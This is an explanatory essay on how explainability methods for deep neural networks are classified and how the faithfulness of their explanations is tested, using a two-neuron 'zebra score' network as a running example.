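# How explainability methods for deep neural networks are classified, and which give faithful explanations

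## Networks, activations and a small worked network

An explainability method turns a trained neural network, and usually some data, into a statement or picture that a person can understand. It may explain the network in general (what has it learned to recognise?) or a single output (why did it label this photograph "zebra"?). Both questions are hard because nobody writes the rules that a neural network follows. A training procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers, step by step, until the network does its task well, and none of those numbers is labelled with its meaning. Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components* starts from the problem that researchers know exactly what arithmetic each neuron in a trained network performs, but not why that arithmetic produces the behaviour they observe.

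### Layers, weights and activations

A neuron in such a network multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and usually passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function. ReLU, a common choice, keeps positive totals and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as its input. A deep network has many layers. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the activations change with the network's input.

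The activations of one layer, written as a list, form a vector *h*. The next layer's activations are σ(*Wh* + *c*), where *W* is the table of weights leading into that layer, *c* is the list of its biases and σ is the nonlinear function.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector for each token. Two kinds of component update these vectors. Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another. MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks work on each position separately and compute *W*₂σ(*W*₁*h* + *c*₁) + *c*₂. A transformer's neurons are the values after σ and before *W*₂. Every component adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. Apart from some rescaling steps, the vector at any layer is the token's starting vector plus everything the components have added so far, so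 researchers can study what each component contributed. At the end, the model converts the last vector into a score, or logit, for every token that could come next.

### Directions and gradients

A layer with two neurons maps each input to a point in a plane, and a layer with *d* neurons maps it to a point in *d*-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of neurons, treated as one unit of meaning. The dot product φ·*h* measures how far an activation vector *h* extends along a direction φ, and is computed by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products. The simplest direction is a single neuron, with weight 1 on that neuron and 0 on all the others.

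Directions matter because they often seem to correspond to concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across contexts, such as "a dog" or "the colour red". A feature is the unit inside the network that researchers take to represent a concept. The survey sets a fairly demanding standard for features: a feature's activation should predict the concept, and changing that activation should change the behaviour associated with the concept. The best-known example of directions corresponding to concepts comes from word embeddings, the vectors that a language model assigns to words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen", as if one direction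 stood for gender and another for royalty.

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks generally represent concepts as directions. In its strong form, any activation vector is approximately a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of that feature in the input. Barez and colleagues find good support for a weaker form, in which some concepts are represented this way, and list counterexamples to the strong form. They treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation.

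Whether single neurons deserve more attention than other directions depends on where they are in the network. In the middle of an MLP block, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neurons' axes different from other directions. Researchers call such axes a privileged basis. The residual stream has no privileged basis, because one could rotate all its vectors and adjust the surrounding weights to match without changing the network's behavior. There is therefore no reason to single out its first coordinate over any other direction.

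Explainability methods also use gradients constantly. The gradient of an output with respect to some quantity is the rate at which the output changes when that quantity changes slightly and everything else at the same level stays fixed. If raising a pixel's brightness by 0.01 raises the "zebra" score by about 0.03, the gradient for that pixel is about 3. Training uses gradients with respect to the weights, while explainability methods more often use gradients with respect to the inputs or activations. Computing these takes little computation, because a single backward pass through the network yields all of them. However, gradients describe only the effect of very small changes. A ReLU neuron whose total is −3 outputs zero and still does after a small nudge, so its gradient is zero, even though raising the total by 4 would make it output 1.

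### Polysemantic neurons

Some neurons respond to a single concept, such as the neurons in early layers of image classifiers that respond to curves. Many others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to explain a network by naming what each neuron represents. The Alignment Forum essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* mentions vision neurons that respond to clusters as different as "poetry" and "dice". It also reports that when the language model GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of the older model GPT-2, its explanations captured more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 of them, under 2 per cent.

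That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a neuron with no short explanation may not be polysemantic but may instead track one concept that the observer does not have. A comment under the essay gives the hypothetical example of a researcher who knows little thermodynamics and is studying a direction that tracks entropy. Its value rises both when the system gets warmer and when two separate gases mix, so the researcher concludes that it represents two things.

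The leading explanation of polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than a layer has dimensions by giving them almost perpendicular directions. Each active feature then also registers weakly as several others, which causes little error as long as most features are absent from most inputs. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in small ReLU networks trained on artificial data.

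Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons do not prove it, citing work by Lecomte and colleagues in which such neurons arose even though the network had enough neurons to give each feature its own.

### Ablation and patching

Looking at activations can show that a neuron is active when stripes are present, but not whether the output depends on that neuron. To test this, researchers use an intervention, in which they change the neuron's activation, let the rest of the network run as usual, and see what happens to the output.

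Ablation removes an activation. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a language model completes with "Rome". If setting the output of an MLP block to zero lowers the score for "Rome", the block evidently contributes something, but it is less clear what. The activations also carry the information that the sentence is in English and states a fact about a location, and ablation can damage any of this along with the identity of the building.

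Choosing the replacement value is also difficult. Zero has no special meaning for most activations, and setting them to zero may put the later layers in a state that no ordinary input produces. Heimersheim and Nanda consider mean ablation, which substitutes the activation's average over a dataset, slightly more principled. Removing any sizeable part of a network also tends to do some harm, whatever the part was for. Li and Subramani (2026) account for this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* by also ablating a random set of components, matched in number and type, and counting only the damage beyond what the random set causes.

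Patching replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on another. To locate the part of the model that processes the landmark, a researcher can run "The Louvre is in" and save the activations, then run "The Colosseum is in" with the output of one MLP block replaced by the saved version, and compare the scores for "Rome" and "Paris". If the model shifts towards "Paris", that block carries information about which landmark the sentence names. The language and form of the sentence are the same in both runs, so they cannot explain the shift. But patching finds only components that handle the difference between the two prompts, so it misses any component that behaves the same way on both, however much the answer depends on it.

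The direction in which activations are copied also matters. The clean prompt produces the behaviour, and the corrupted prompt is an altered version of that prompt. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the behaviour depends on the original activation, while copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is enough to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two tests can disagree. If a component C is active only when both A and B are, corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour, but restoring A alone does not bring it back because B is still corrupted. If C needs only one of the two, corrupting A has no effect while B is intact, and restoring A is enough. A null result from one test is therefore weak evidence that a component plays no part in the behaviour.

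Researchers can patch a whole layer, an attention head, one neuron or any direction in activation space. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) treats patching one neuron as a special case of patching along a direction, where the direction is the neuron's axis. Patching each component takes a separate run, so for large models researchers often estimate the effects by multiplying the difference between the original and patched-in activations by the gradient of the output.

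Interventions have also given some reason to doubt the bad reputation of single neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how the language model Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, so that "The parents" leads to "are" and not "is". They kept about 200 MLP neurons, set the others to their mean activations, and found the model's preference for the correct verb almost unchanged. When they used the MLP blocks' outputs, after multiplication by *W*₂, instead of the neurons' activations, they needed sets about a hundred times larger. They suspect that the privileged basis explains the difference. A small set of neurons can thus account for a behaviour, but this result doesn't show what each neuron in the set represents.

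### The small network

Real networks rarely allow anyone to check an explanation against the full truth. A network with two neurons does, and the following one serves as the running example. It has two inputs. The first, *s*, is 1 if a picture contains stripes and 0 if it does not; the second, *g*, does the same for grass. The network computes

*a* = *s* + *g*

*b* = *s* − *g*

*y* = *a* + *b* = 2*s*

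where *a* and *b* are the activations of its two neurons and *y* is its output, a "zebra score". Every weight is 1 except the one from grass to neuron *b*, which is −1. The network has no biases and no nonlinear function, a simplification that allows *b* to take a negative value, as a ReLU neuron could not. Only four inputs are possible.

| Stripes (*s*) | Grass (*g*) | Neuron *a* | Neuron *b* | Zebra score (*y*) |
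|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Adding grass to a picture raises *a* by 1 and lowers *b* by 1, whether or not the picture has stripes. Both neurons also respond to stripes, so each is modestly polysemantic, and no single word describes either one well.

Superposition plays no part in this, since the layer has two dimensions and only two concepts to represent. The concepts lie along directions other than the neurons' axes. Half the sum of the activations, (*a* + *b*)/2, equals *s* in every row of the table, and half the difference, (*a* − *b*)/2, equals *g*. These two directions are perpendicular. The Alignment Forum essay describes a similar case, in which a network multiplies two numbers *x* and *y* by approximating (*x* + *y*)²/4 and (*x* − *y*)²/4 and subtracting the second. Someone who varied one number at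 a time would find neurons that respond to both and might call them polysemantic, although the problem has only two dimensions. The essay concedes that one could equally take the sum and the difference as the natural features and blame the observer for expecting *x* and *y*. The small network can be read the same way, since its neurons look mixed to someone who thinks in terms of stripes and grass.

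Grass can therefore be read from the activations without error, but its contributions to the score cancel because neuron *a* adds +*g* and neuron *b* adds −*g*. The gradients match the table. Because the network is linear, the gradient of the score is 2 with respect to stripes and 0 with respect to grass for every input. The gradient with respect to each neuron is 1, so the output depends on both neurons, and both carry information about grass, even though grass has no effect on the output.

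The three equations are the network's complete mechanism, so anyone can use them to check whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it correctly describes what the network computes. For example, it is true that the hidden layer contains information about grass, but false that the network uses grass to recognise zebras, even if every zebra photograph in the collection was taken on a savannah. A method that explains this network correctly may still fail on a model with billions of weights, but an error here cannot be attributed to the network's size.

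## How explainability methods are classified

Researchers have published so many explainability methods that classifying them has become a research topic of its own. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) draws on more than 50 surveys. The field's name also varies. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) use "explainability" for understanding why a system produced an output and "interpretability" for understanding how it works inside, but they acknowledge that no definitions are universally accepted. The surveys agree on little except three basic distinctions.

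### The standard distinctions

A local explanation accounts for one output, while a global explanation describes the whole model. For the small network, "the stripes in this picture added 2 to the zebra score and the grass added nothing" is a local explanation, and "the score is always twice the stripes input" is a global one. They hardly differ here because the network is linear, so each input has the same effect in every picture. In a network with ReLU neurons, grass might affect the score only in pictures that push some neuron above zero, so an explanation of one output could be wrong for another.

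Explainability can also be built in or post-hoc. Built-in explainability, sometimes called intrinsic or ante-hoc, comes from choosing a model that people can follow, such as a small decision tree, whose branches anyone can trace from the input to the answer. Post-hoc methods explain a model after its training. For example, researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a labelled property, such as the presence of stripes, from the activations of a trained network.

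Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, reports the common assumption that models such as decision trees are less accurate than deep networks, along with Rudin's opposing view that they could handle most problems given enough time and expertise. Speith adds that these models stay understandable only while they are small, so a very large decision tree may itself need a post-hoc method. Neural networks can have built-in explanations too. A concept bottleneck model has a layer in which each neuron must represent one concept from a list written by people, and it computes its answer from that layer. Barez and colleagues note that the model is less accurate when the list omits something the task requires.

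The remaining distinction is between model-agnostic and model-specific methods. A model-agnostic method works on any kind of model. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a widely used example, alters one input many times, records the model's responses and fits a simple model to the altered inputs and responses. The simple model's coefficients indicate which parts of the input mattered. A method that relies on gradients is model-specific because it doesn't work on models without them, such as decision trees. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka classify mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations that produce a network's behaviour, as post-hoc and model-specific.

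These distinctions help someone choose a tool, but they are coarse. For example, probing, reading through one neuron's activations, and training a sparse autoencoder are all post-hoc and need access to the inside of the network, yet they produce explanations in very different ways. A sparse autoencoder is a model that learns to rebuild activations from a few active units out of a large dictionary.

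### What taxonomies sort by

Speith reviewed eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 that contained or proposed taxonomies, and found that they classified explainability methods in four ways. Samek and Müller sort methods by functioning, meaning how a method extracts information from a model. It may perturb the inputs, use the model's structure (by computing gradients, for instance) or combine explanations from other methods. McDermid and colleagues sort by result, which can be importance scores, a simpler surrogate model that imitates the original, or representative examples.

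Five of the papers take what Speith calls the conceptual approach. They describe each method along several separate dimensions, such as whether it is local or global, and can add more dimensions as needed; Sokol and Flach propose over 30. The other four papers mix these approaches. They divide methods into built-in and post-hoc, divide the post-hoc ones into model-agnostic and model-specific, and then sort them into explanations by simplification, explanations by feature relevance, visual explanations and local explanations.

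The mixed approach is the least satisfactory because the groups at its lowest level overlap. LIME belongs in all four: it fits a simpler model, the coefficients measure relevance, a user can display them as a picture, and they concern a single output. Sorting only by functioning or only by result avoids this overlap but leaves out the other property. Perturbing inputs can produce importance scores or a surrogate model, and surrogate models can also be derived from the network's structure.

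Papers with comparable categories can still classify the same method differently. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT both score the parts of an input. McDermid and colleagues call DeepLIFT perturbation-based and integrated gradients gradient-based, while Samek and Müller put integrated gradients with the perturbation methods and DeepLIFT with the methods that exploit structure. TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which measures how sensitive an output is to a concept such as "striped", appears as a concept model in one taxonomy and as a meta-explanation in another.

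Speith's main solution is to keep the conceptual approach and add functioning, result and output format as further dimensions. A method can take several values in one dimension. This removes the contradictions, but a taxonomy gives less of an overview the more dimensions it has, as Speith acknowledges when discussing the scheme with 30 dimensions.

### Søgaard's critique and his alternative

Søgaard (2021), in *Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks*, examined ten taxonomies and found each redundant, incomplete or inconsistent. The taxonomy by Carvalho and colleagues (2019) is redundant because it separates built-in from post-hoc methods and also "in-model" from "post-model" methods, which are the same two groups. The one by Atanasova and colleagues (2020) is incomplete because it recognises only methods based on gradients, perturbations or simplification, which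 leaves out methods that display a transformer's attention weights.

A taxonomy is inconsistent when it presents answers to different questions as alternatives. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) sorts explanations into examples, attribution, rules and hidden semantics (the meaning of hidden neurons or layers). Søgaard objects that examples and rules are forms an explanation can take, whereas hidden semantics refers to the part of the model under study. An explanation that uses a network's hidden semantics to work out an attribution fits two categories.

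Six methods appeared in more than one of the surveys, and the surveys classified four of them differently. Six is a small number, but these methods are among the best known in the field, so one would expect the surveys to agree on them. Most of the surveys call LIME local, for example, but Das and colleagues (2020) call it both local and global, presumably because one can run it on thousands of inputs and average the results.

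Søgaard also rejects the distinction between built-in and post-hoc methods, which most of the taxonomies use. When a method explains a single output, "post-hoc" means after the model has produced that output, but for a probe it means after the model has been trained. The boundary is also blurry, because researchers could train a probe alongside the network during the last pass through the training data. These objections are weaker for methods that start from a finished network, as most of the disputed methods do.

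He keeps the distinction between local and global but redefines it. A method is global if and only if it fits parameters of its own to a sample of data, by minimising some objective. For a probe, the parameters *v* minimise the sum over the sample of

ℓ(*v*(*h*(*x*)), *p*(*x*))

where *h*(*x*) is the layer's activation vector for input *x*, *p*(*x*) is the label the probe should predict, and the loss ℓ measures how far the prediction is from the label. A method that fits nothing to a sample is local. Running a local method on many inputs and averaging the results does not make it global, which settles the dispute about averages.

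Søgaard then combines this distinction with a second one, between backward and forward methods, to form a table with four cells. Backward methods use a backward pass through the network, which carries gradients or relevance scores from the output towards the input. Forward methods use only ordinary runs of the network.

| | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|
| **Local** | Attention weights, LIME | Gradients, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT |
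| **Global** | Probes, clustering of activations | Dynamic sparse training, gradient-based weight pruning |

Because the cells do not overlap, Søgaard can make claims about whole classes of methods. For instance, he observes that local backward methods always produce attributions, which are scores for the parts of an input. More controversially, he claims that only global methods can be unfaithful.

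Søgaard's definition of "global" also has awkward cases. LIME fits parameters, but only to altered copies of a single input. Søgaard counts it as local, which makes sense if global methods are those that need a representative sample. Feature visualisation, which synthesises an input that excites a chosen unit as strongly as possible, is harder to classify. It needs no sample, so it seems to be local by his definition, but its purpose is to describe what the unit responds to in general.

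A larger limitation, for anyone comparing ways of finding concepts in a network, is that probes and sparse autoencoders are both classed as global, because each fits parameters to a sample. A probe's loss contains *p*(*x*), a concept label that somebody had to supply, whereas a sparse autoencoder's loss uses no concept labels and instead compares its output with *h*(*x*) and penalises the use of many units at once.

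### Concepts from labels and concepts from data

Surveys of concept analysis, which ties human concepts to vectors in a network's layers, classify methods by whether people define the concepts in advance. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022) compares more than thirty methods and lists supervision as the first aspect on which they differ. People define the concepts for a supervised method by providing sample data, while an unsupervised method finds them in the activations. Network Dissection, a supervised method, matches individual units of an image classifier with concepts that people have marked in a collection of images. ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanations) is unsupervised. It cuts images into patches, groups the patches whose activation vectors are similar and treats the centre of each group as a concept.

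*Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) explains that supervised methods check whether a network encodes a given concept, while unsupervised methods try to identify which concepts it has learned. Only an unsupervised method can therefore discover a concept that nobody thought to label, but it may also return units that no one can interpret. The term "unsupervised" refers only to how a method finds its units. As Lee and colleagues point out, people must still label the results by looking at each group of patches and deciding that it shows, say, wheels.

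Taxonomies differ in how much importance they give this split. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019) places supervised and unsupervised ways of learning high-level features in one category, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) includes both supervised classifiers and unsupervised probes under concept-based interpretability. In *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), Räuker, Ho and colleagues reviewed over 300 works and sorted methods by the part of the network they explain: weights, neurons, subnetworks or whole representations. They did so because how a technique operates on a network usually matters more to an engineer than whether it does so during or after training. But their chapter on neurons groups Network Dissection with input synthesis and neuron ablation, so a reader who wants to know whether an explanation depends on human labels has to check each method separately.

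The word "supervised" also causes confusion because it more often describes how a model learned its task. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (Burkart and Huber, 2020) uses it in that sense, to refer to models that learned from labelled examples, whatever method is used to explain them. The two meanings are independent. An image classifier that learned from photographs labelled "zebra" is a supervised network, but a sparse autoencoder trained on its activations is an unsupervised explainability method. A language model learns to predict the next token without any concept labels, but a probe that reads the grammatical number of a noun from its activations is a supervised method. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* notes that activation maximisation, the optimisation behind feature visualisation, first appeared in work on unsupervised networks and was later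 applied to a supervised image classifier. The technique required no concept labels in either case.

### From correlation to causation

Barez and colleagues classify methods by the strength of the claims that their evidence can support. Behavioural methods, such as benchmarks, are at one end of the spectrum and record what a model does in response to its inputs. Input attribution identifies the parts of an input that influence the output, and concept-based methods such as probes reveal what information the activations contain, but neither shows how the network processes that information. Mechanistic methods are at the other end and must both examine the network's internals and use interventions such as ablation or patching to establish cause and effect. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka make a similar distinction within mechanistic interpretability, between approaches that only observe a network and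 those that intervene on it.

In the small network, a probe would detect grass perfectly, but this evidence is correlational and does not show whether the zebra score depends on grass. Changing the two neurons by hand, exactly as grass changes them, leaves the zebra score the same, which shows that it does not depend on grass.

Gathering causal evidence takes computing power and researchers' time, and it slows progress. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend mechanistic methods for questions that less demanding methods cannot settle. One example is whether a model lacks a dangerous capability, since a behavioural test can confirm that a capability is present but cannot prove that it is absent.

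Their spectrum ranks evidence more reliably than it ranks techniques, because the strength of an explanation depends on how researchers used the method. Their comparison of the main approaches classifies probes as concept-based and sparse autoencoders as mechanistic, the stronger kind of evidence. But they also write that a probe's findings become mechanistic once researchers use the direction it found to intervene on the model, and that many of the features sparse autoencoders extract may have no causal role. By their criteria, a sparse autoencoder whose features nobody has tested by intervention offers only a description.

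### Four families

None of these schemes divides the field into supervised methods, unsupervised methods, manual inspection and input-space visualisation, although each of the four appears in at least one scheme. The four families are therefore a working division, not an established taxonomy.

| Family | Definition | Example from the small network |
|---|---|---|
| **Supervised methods** | The method fits its explanation to examples that people have labelled with a concept chosen in advance. | Using pictures labelled "grass" or "no grass", a probe finds the direction (*a* − *b*)/2. |
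| **Unsupervised methods** | The method finds its units by optimising an objective, without concept labels. | A decomposition of the activations returns two directions, which somebody then has to name. |
| **Manual inspection** | A person forms the explanation by looking at activations, weights or the effects of interventions. | A researcher notices that grass raises *a* and lowers *b* by the same amount. |
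| **Input-space visualisation** | The explanation takes the form of an input, or of a weighting of the parts of an input. | For a picture with both stripes and grass, a map gives 2 to the stripes and 0 to the grass. |

The closest published match is in *Concept-Monitor* (2023), a paper about tracking what neurons learn during training. It groups earlier work on individual neurons into visualisation, manual inspection and automatic methods, and notes that some automatic methods require data labelled with predefined concepts. The grouping covers only single neurons, so it has no category for methods such as sparse autoencoders, which look for meaningful directions across a whole layer.

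Manual inspection should be its own family because its weaknesses differ from those of fitted methods. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021), a survey of work on language models, describes how researchers display a neuron's activations over a set of sentences and try to identify the concept behind them. It lists several drawbacks: the judgement is subjective, nobody can examine billions of neurons, polysemantic neurons are hard to interpret, and looking at neurons one by one misses concepts that several neurons represent together.

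That survey calls this procedure "visualization", but *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020) uses the same word for methods that highlight the characteristics of an input that strongly influence the output. Input-space visualisation includes such highlighting and synthesised images. It excludes plots of a network's weights, even if they help researchers, because they show neither an input nor the parts of one.

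All four families are post-hoc, since they start from a trained network. A concept bottleneck model falls outside them, even though its training uses concept labels. The families correspond less closely to the distinction between model-agnostic and model-specific methods. Probes, sparse autoencoders and neuron inspection all require access to activations or weights, while an input-space visualisation may need only the model's outputs, as when LIME highlights the parts of a photograph that mattered. A method's family also does not determine how strong its evidence is, because researchers can follow up any of these methods with an intervention.

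### Why the families overlap

The division into families combines two criteria, so it has a milder form of the fault that Søgaard found in the older taxonomies. The first is the source of the units in which the explanation is expressed. Supervised methods use concepts that people chose and labelled, and unsupervised methods derive their units from an objective. In manual inspection, a person proposes the units after looking at the network. The second criterion is where the explanation appears, either inside the network as a statement about neurons or directions, or in input space as an image or highlighted text. Only input-space visualisation is defined by the second criterion.

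A method can therefore belong to two families. Schwalbe lists feature visualisation among the unsupervised methods. This is correct if methods are classified by where their units come from, because producing the image requires no concept labels. The image is itself an input, so feature visualisation is also an input-space visualisation. Putting it in only one family would hide either how the method works or what the user sees.

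Studies often combine manual inspection with input-space visualisation. Barez and colleagues report that researchers in 2015 and 2016 examined the neurons of language networks by hand and found some that tracked quotations, brackets or the length of a line. A researcher might, for example, colour each character of a text according to one neuron's activation and conclude that the neuron is active inside quotation marks. The coloured text is an input-space visualisation, and the conclusion comes from manual inspection. Either can fail without the other. The colours may record the activations correctly while the researcher misreads the pattern, perhaps because every quotation in the text is also a question.

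An ordinary attribution map scores each part of one input for its contribution to the output. These maps are hard to classify by who supplied the units, because the units are pixels or words that come with the input, and no one has to label, optimise for or propose a concept. The map may give its highest scores to a zebra's flank, but it doesn't show whether the network responded to the stripes, the outline of the body or the contrast with the background. A person who looks at the map and says "stripes" has added that concept to the explanation.

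## What makes an explanation faithful or merely plausible

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion paper about models that process language, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible to the extent that people find it convincing. For example, someone who sees a map highlighting a zebra's flank may say that the network detects stripes. This is plausible because people expect a zebra detector to use stripes, but it may not be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg criticize researchers for often conflating the two, and give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge relies on a reason the model never used and can't detect the mistake from the explanation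 itself.

The two properties vary independently, as four explanations of the small network show.

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Plausible** | "It looks for stripes." | "It looks for stripes on grass." |
| **Implausible** | "It scores a striped deckchair as highly as a zebra." | "It looks for pictures without grass." |

The explanation "It looks for stripes on grass" is convincing because people know that zebras live on grassland and that most photographs of them show stripes and grass. A picture with stripes and grass has a zebra score of 2. Removing the grass leaves the score at 2, and removing the stripes lowers it to 0, so the grass contributes nothing. The deckchair explanation is correct, though it sounds absurd, because the network's only information about the animal is whether the picture contains stripes.

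### What an explanation is faithful to

Jacovi and Goldberg admit that "how the model reached its output" is vague. An explanation might describe a single output, the network's behaviour over a set of inputs, or the network's internal mechanism, and it can be right about one and wrong about another.

Suppose that stripes and grass always appear together or not at all in a collection of photographs. The explanation "The score is twice the grass input" then predicts every output correctly for that collection, but it is false about the mechanism and would predict the wrong score for a photograph of a zebra on sand. Even matching the network's output on every possible input doesn't make an explanation faithful. A second network whose neurons compute *a* = 2*s* and *b* = 0, with *y* = *a* + *b* as before, gives the same zebra score as the original on all four inputs. Yet the explanation "Both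 neurons respond to grass, and their responses cancel" is true only of the original.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, makes a similar distinction. It reserves the term "mechanistic interpretability" for explanations of the real causal mechanism, rather than "epistemic" explanations, which may be useful rules of thumb for prediction even if they have little basis in reality.

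The choice of target decides which tests make sense. Jacovi and Goldberg identified three assumptions behind the tests in use, without endorsing them. Under the model assumption, two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, so a method that gives different explanations for two models with the same predictions must be unfaithful. The pair of networks above is a counterexample, at least when the target is the mechanism, because correct accounts of their mechanisms must differ. The prediction assumption applies the same idea to a single model, so similar inputs that get similar outputs should have similar explanations. The linearity assumption holds that some parts of an input matter more than others and that each contributes independently. Without a similar assumption, a map with one score for each word or pixel could not be a faithful explanation.

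### Deleting parts of the input

The most common tests of faithfulness to a single output delete parts of the input. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned two of them into a benchmark, which covers seven collections of text where people have marked the words or sentences that support the correct answer. Such a set of supporting words is called a rationale. Write *m*(*x*)ⱼ for the probability that a model gives to its predicted answer *j* on input *x*, and *r* for the rationale that an explainability method proposes. The two scores are

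comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*)ⱼ − *m*(*x* without *r*)ⱼ

sufficiency = *m*(*x*)ⱼ − *m*(*r* alone)ⱼ

Comprehensiveness, the deletion score, should be high because the model's confidence should fall when the words it relied on are removed. Sufficiency should be low, despite its name, because those words alone should produce nearly the same confidence as the full text. The following results are for the small network's picture with both stripes and grass, using the zebra score in place of a probability.

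| Proposed rationale | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 2 − 0 = 2 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| Grass | 2 − 2 = 0 | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| Stripes and grass | 2 − 0 = 2 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

The tests reject grass, but they do not distinguish the correct rationale from the padded one. A rationale that named the entire input would always get a perfect result on both. For methods that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues limit this problem by fixing the share of words to delete. They remove the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words by score and average the results, so a method that ranks irrelevant words first does worse.

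Redundancy causes the opposite error. If a film review contains two sentences that are each enough for a negative verdict, deleting one barely changes the model's output, so a rationale that names only that sentence looks unfaithful even if the model used it. The linearity assumption fails because the effect of each sentence depends on whether the other is present. Deletion also produces inputs unlike any in the model's training data, a problem researchers have studied mostly with images.

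DeYoung and colleagues also measured plausibility, by checking how highly each method ranked the words that people had marked. Their measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, is 1 if all the marked words rank above all the others. The results below compare three ways of scoring words with random scores, on two of the collections. In one the model judges film reviews, and in the other (e-SNLI) it decides whether one sentence follows from another.

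| Scores from | Reviews: human agreement | Reviews: comprehensiveness | e-SNLI: human agreement | e-SNLI: comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.395 | 0.105 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.416 | 0.180 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.513 | 0.437 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.357 | 0.081 |

On the film reviews, ranking the methods by agreement with people gives exactly the reverse of ranking them by faithfulness. Attention weights highlight the words that people would pick, while LIME, which barely beats random scores on agreement, finds the words whose removal affects the model most. On the sentence pairs, LIME leads on both measures. How well a method agrees with people therefore doesn't indicate how faithfully it explains the model.

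### Intervening inside the network

Deletion tests do not examine the network's internals, so they cannot distinguish two mechanisms that produce the same outputs. Researchers have to intervene on activations to support a claim about the mechanism. Barez and colleagues call a circuit, meaning a subset of the network's components and connections, necessary for a behaviour if ablating it degrades the behaviour. They call it sufficient if the behaviour survives when researchers replace everything outside the circuit with activations from a corrupted input. Few circuits are small, necessary and sufficient. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of a behaviour's variation.

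Two further procedures test what a component represents. An interchange intervention replaces the activations that supposedly carry some variable with those from another input, and checks whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. For example, one explanation of the small network is that it carries stripes along the direction (*a* + *b*)/2. A picture of bare grass gives *a* = 1 and *b* = −1, so its value along that direction is 0. Replacing this with the value 1 from a picture that has only stripes, while leaving the grass direction unchanged, gives *a* = 2, *b* = 0 and a score of 2, as predicted. The rival explanation, that neuron *a* carries stripes by itself, fails the same test because neuron *a* is 1 in both pictures, so copying it over leaves the score at 0.

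Causal scrubbing starts from a hypothesis about which inputs the network treats alike, and swaps activations between those inputs. If the network detected stripes on grass, it would treat a picture with only stripes the same as an empty picture, since neither has the combination. Replacing the striped picture's activations with the empty picture's changes the score from 2 to 0, which refutes the hypothesis.

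### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

An explanation of a model's general behaviour should let someone predict outputs they have not seen. When the explanation is itself a model, such as a decision tree fitted to imitate a network, researchers can count how often the two agree, which is called fidelity. Otherwise, people have to make the predictions. In forward simulation, which Jacovi and Goldberg credit to Doshi-Velez and Kim, participants see an input and an explanation but not the model, and guess the output.

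People can often guess the output from the input alone, so Barez and colleagues recommend subtracting the accuracy of participants who receive no explanation from the accuracy of those who do. The choice of inputs matters at least as much. In a collection of pictures where stripes and grass always appear together, the explanations "stripes on grass", "stripes" and "grass" all lead to perfect predictions. Only pictures for which these explanations predict different outputs can distinguish them, and someone must think of the alternative explanations first to find such pictures.

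### Why human approval measures plausibility

Forward simulation compares people's answers with what the model does. In most other studies with people, researchers either ask them to rate explanations or compare explanations with evidence that annotators have marked. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that neither method belongs in a test of faithfulness. They say people cannot judge whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning, because anyone who understood that reasoning would not need the explanation. People could judge this for networks like the running example, whose mechanism is fully known, but human ratings are unnecessary there.

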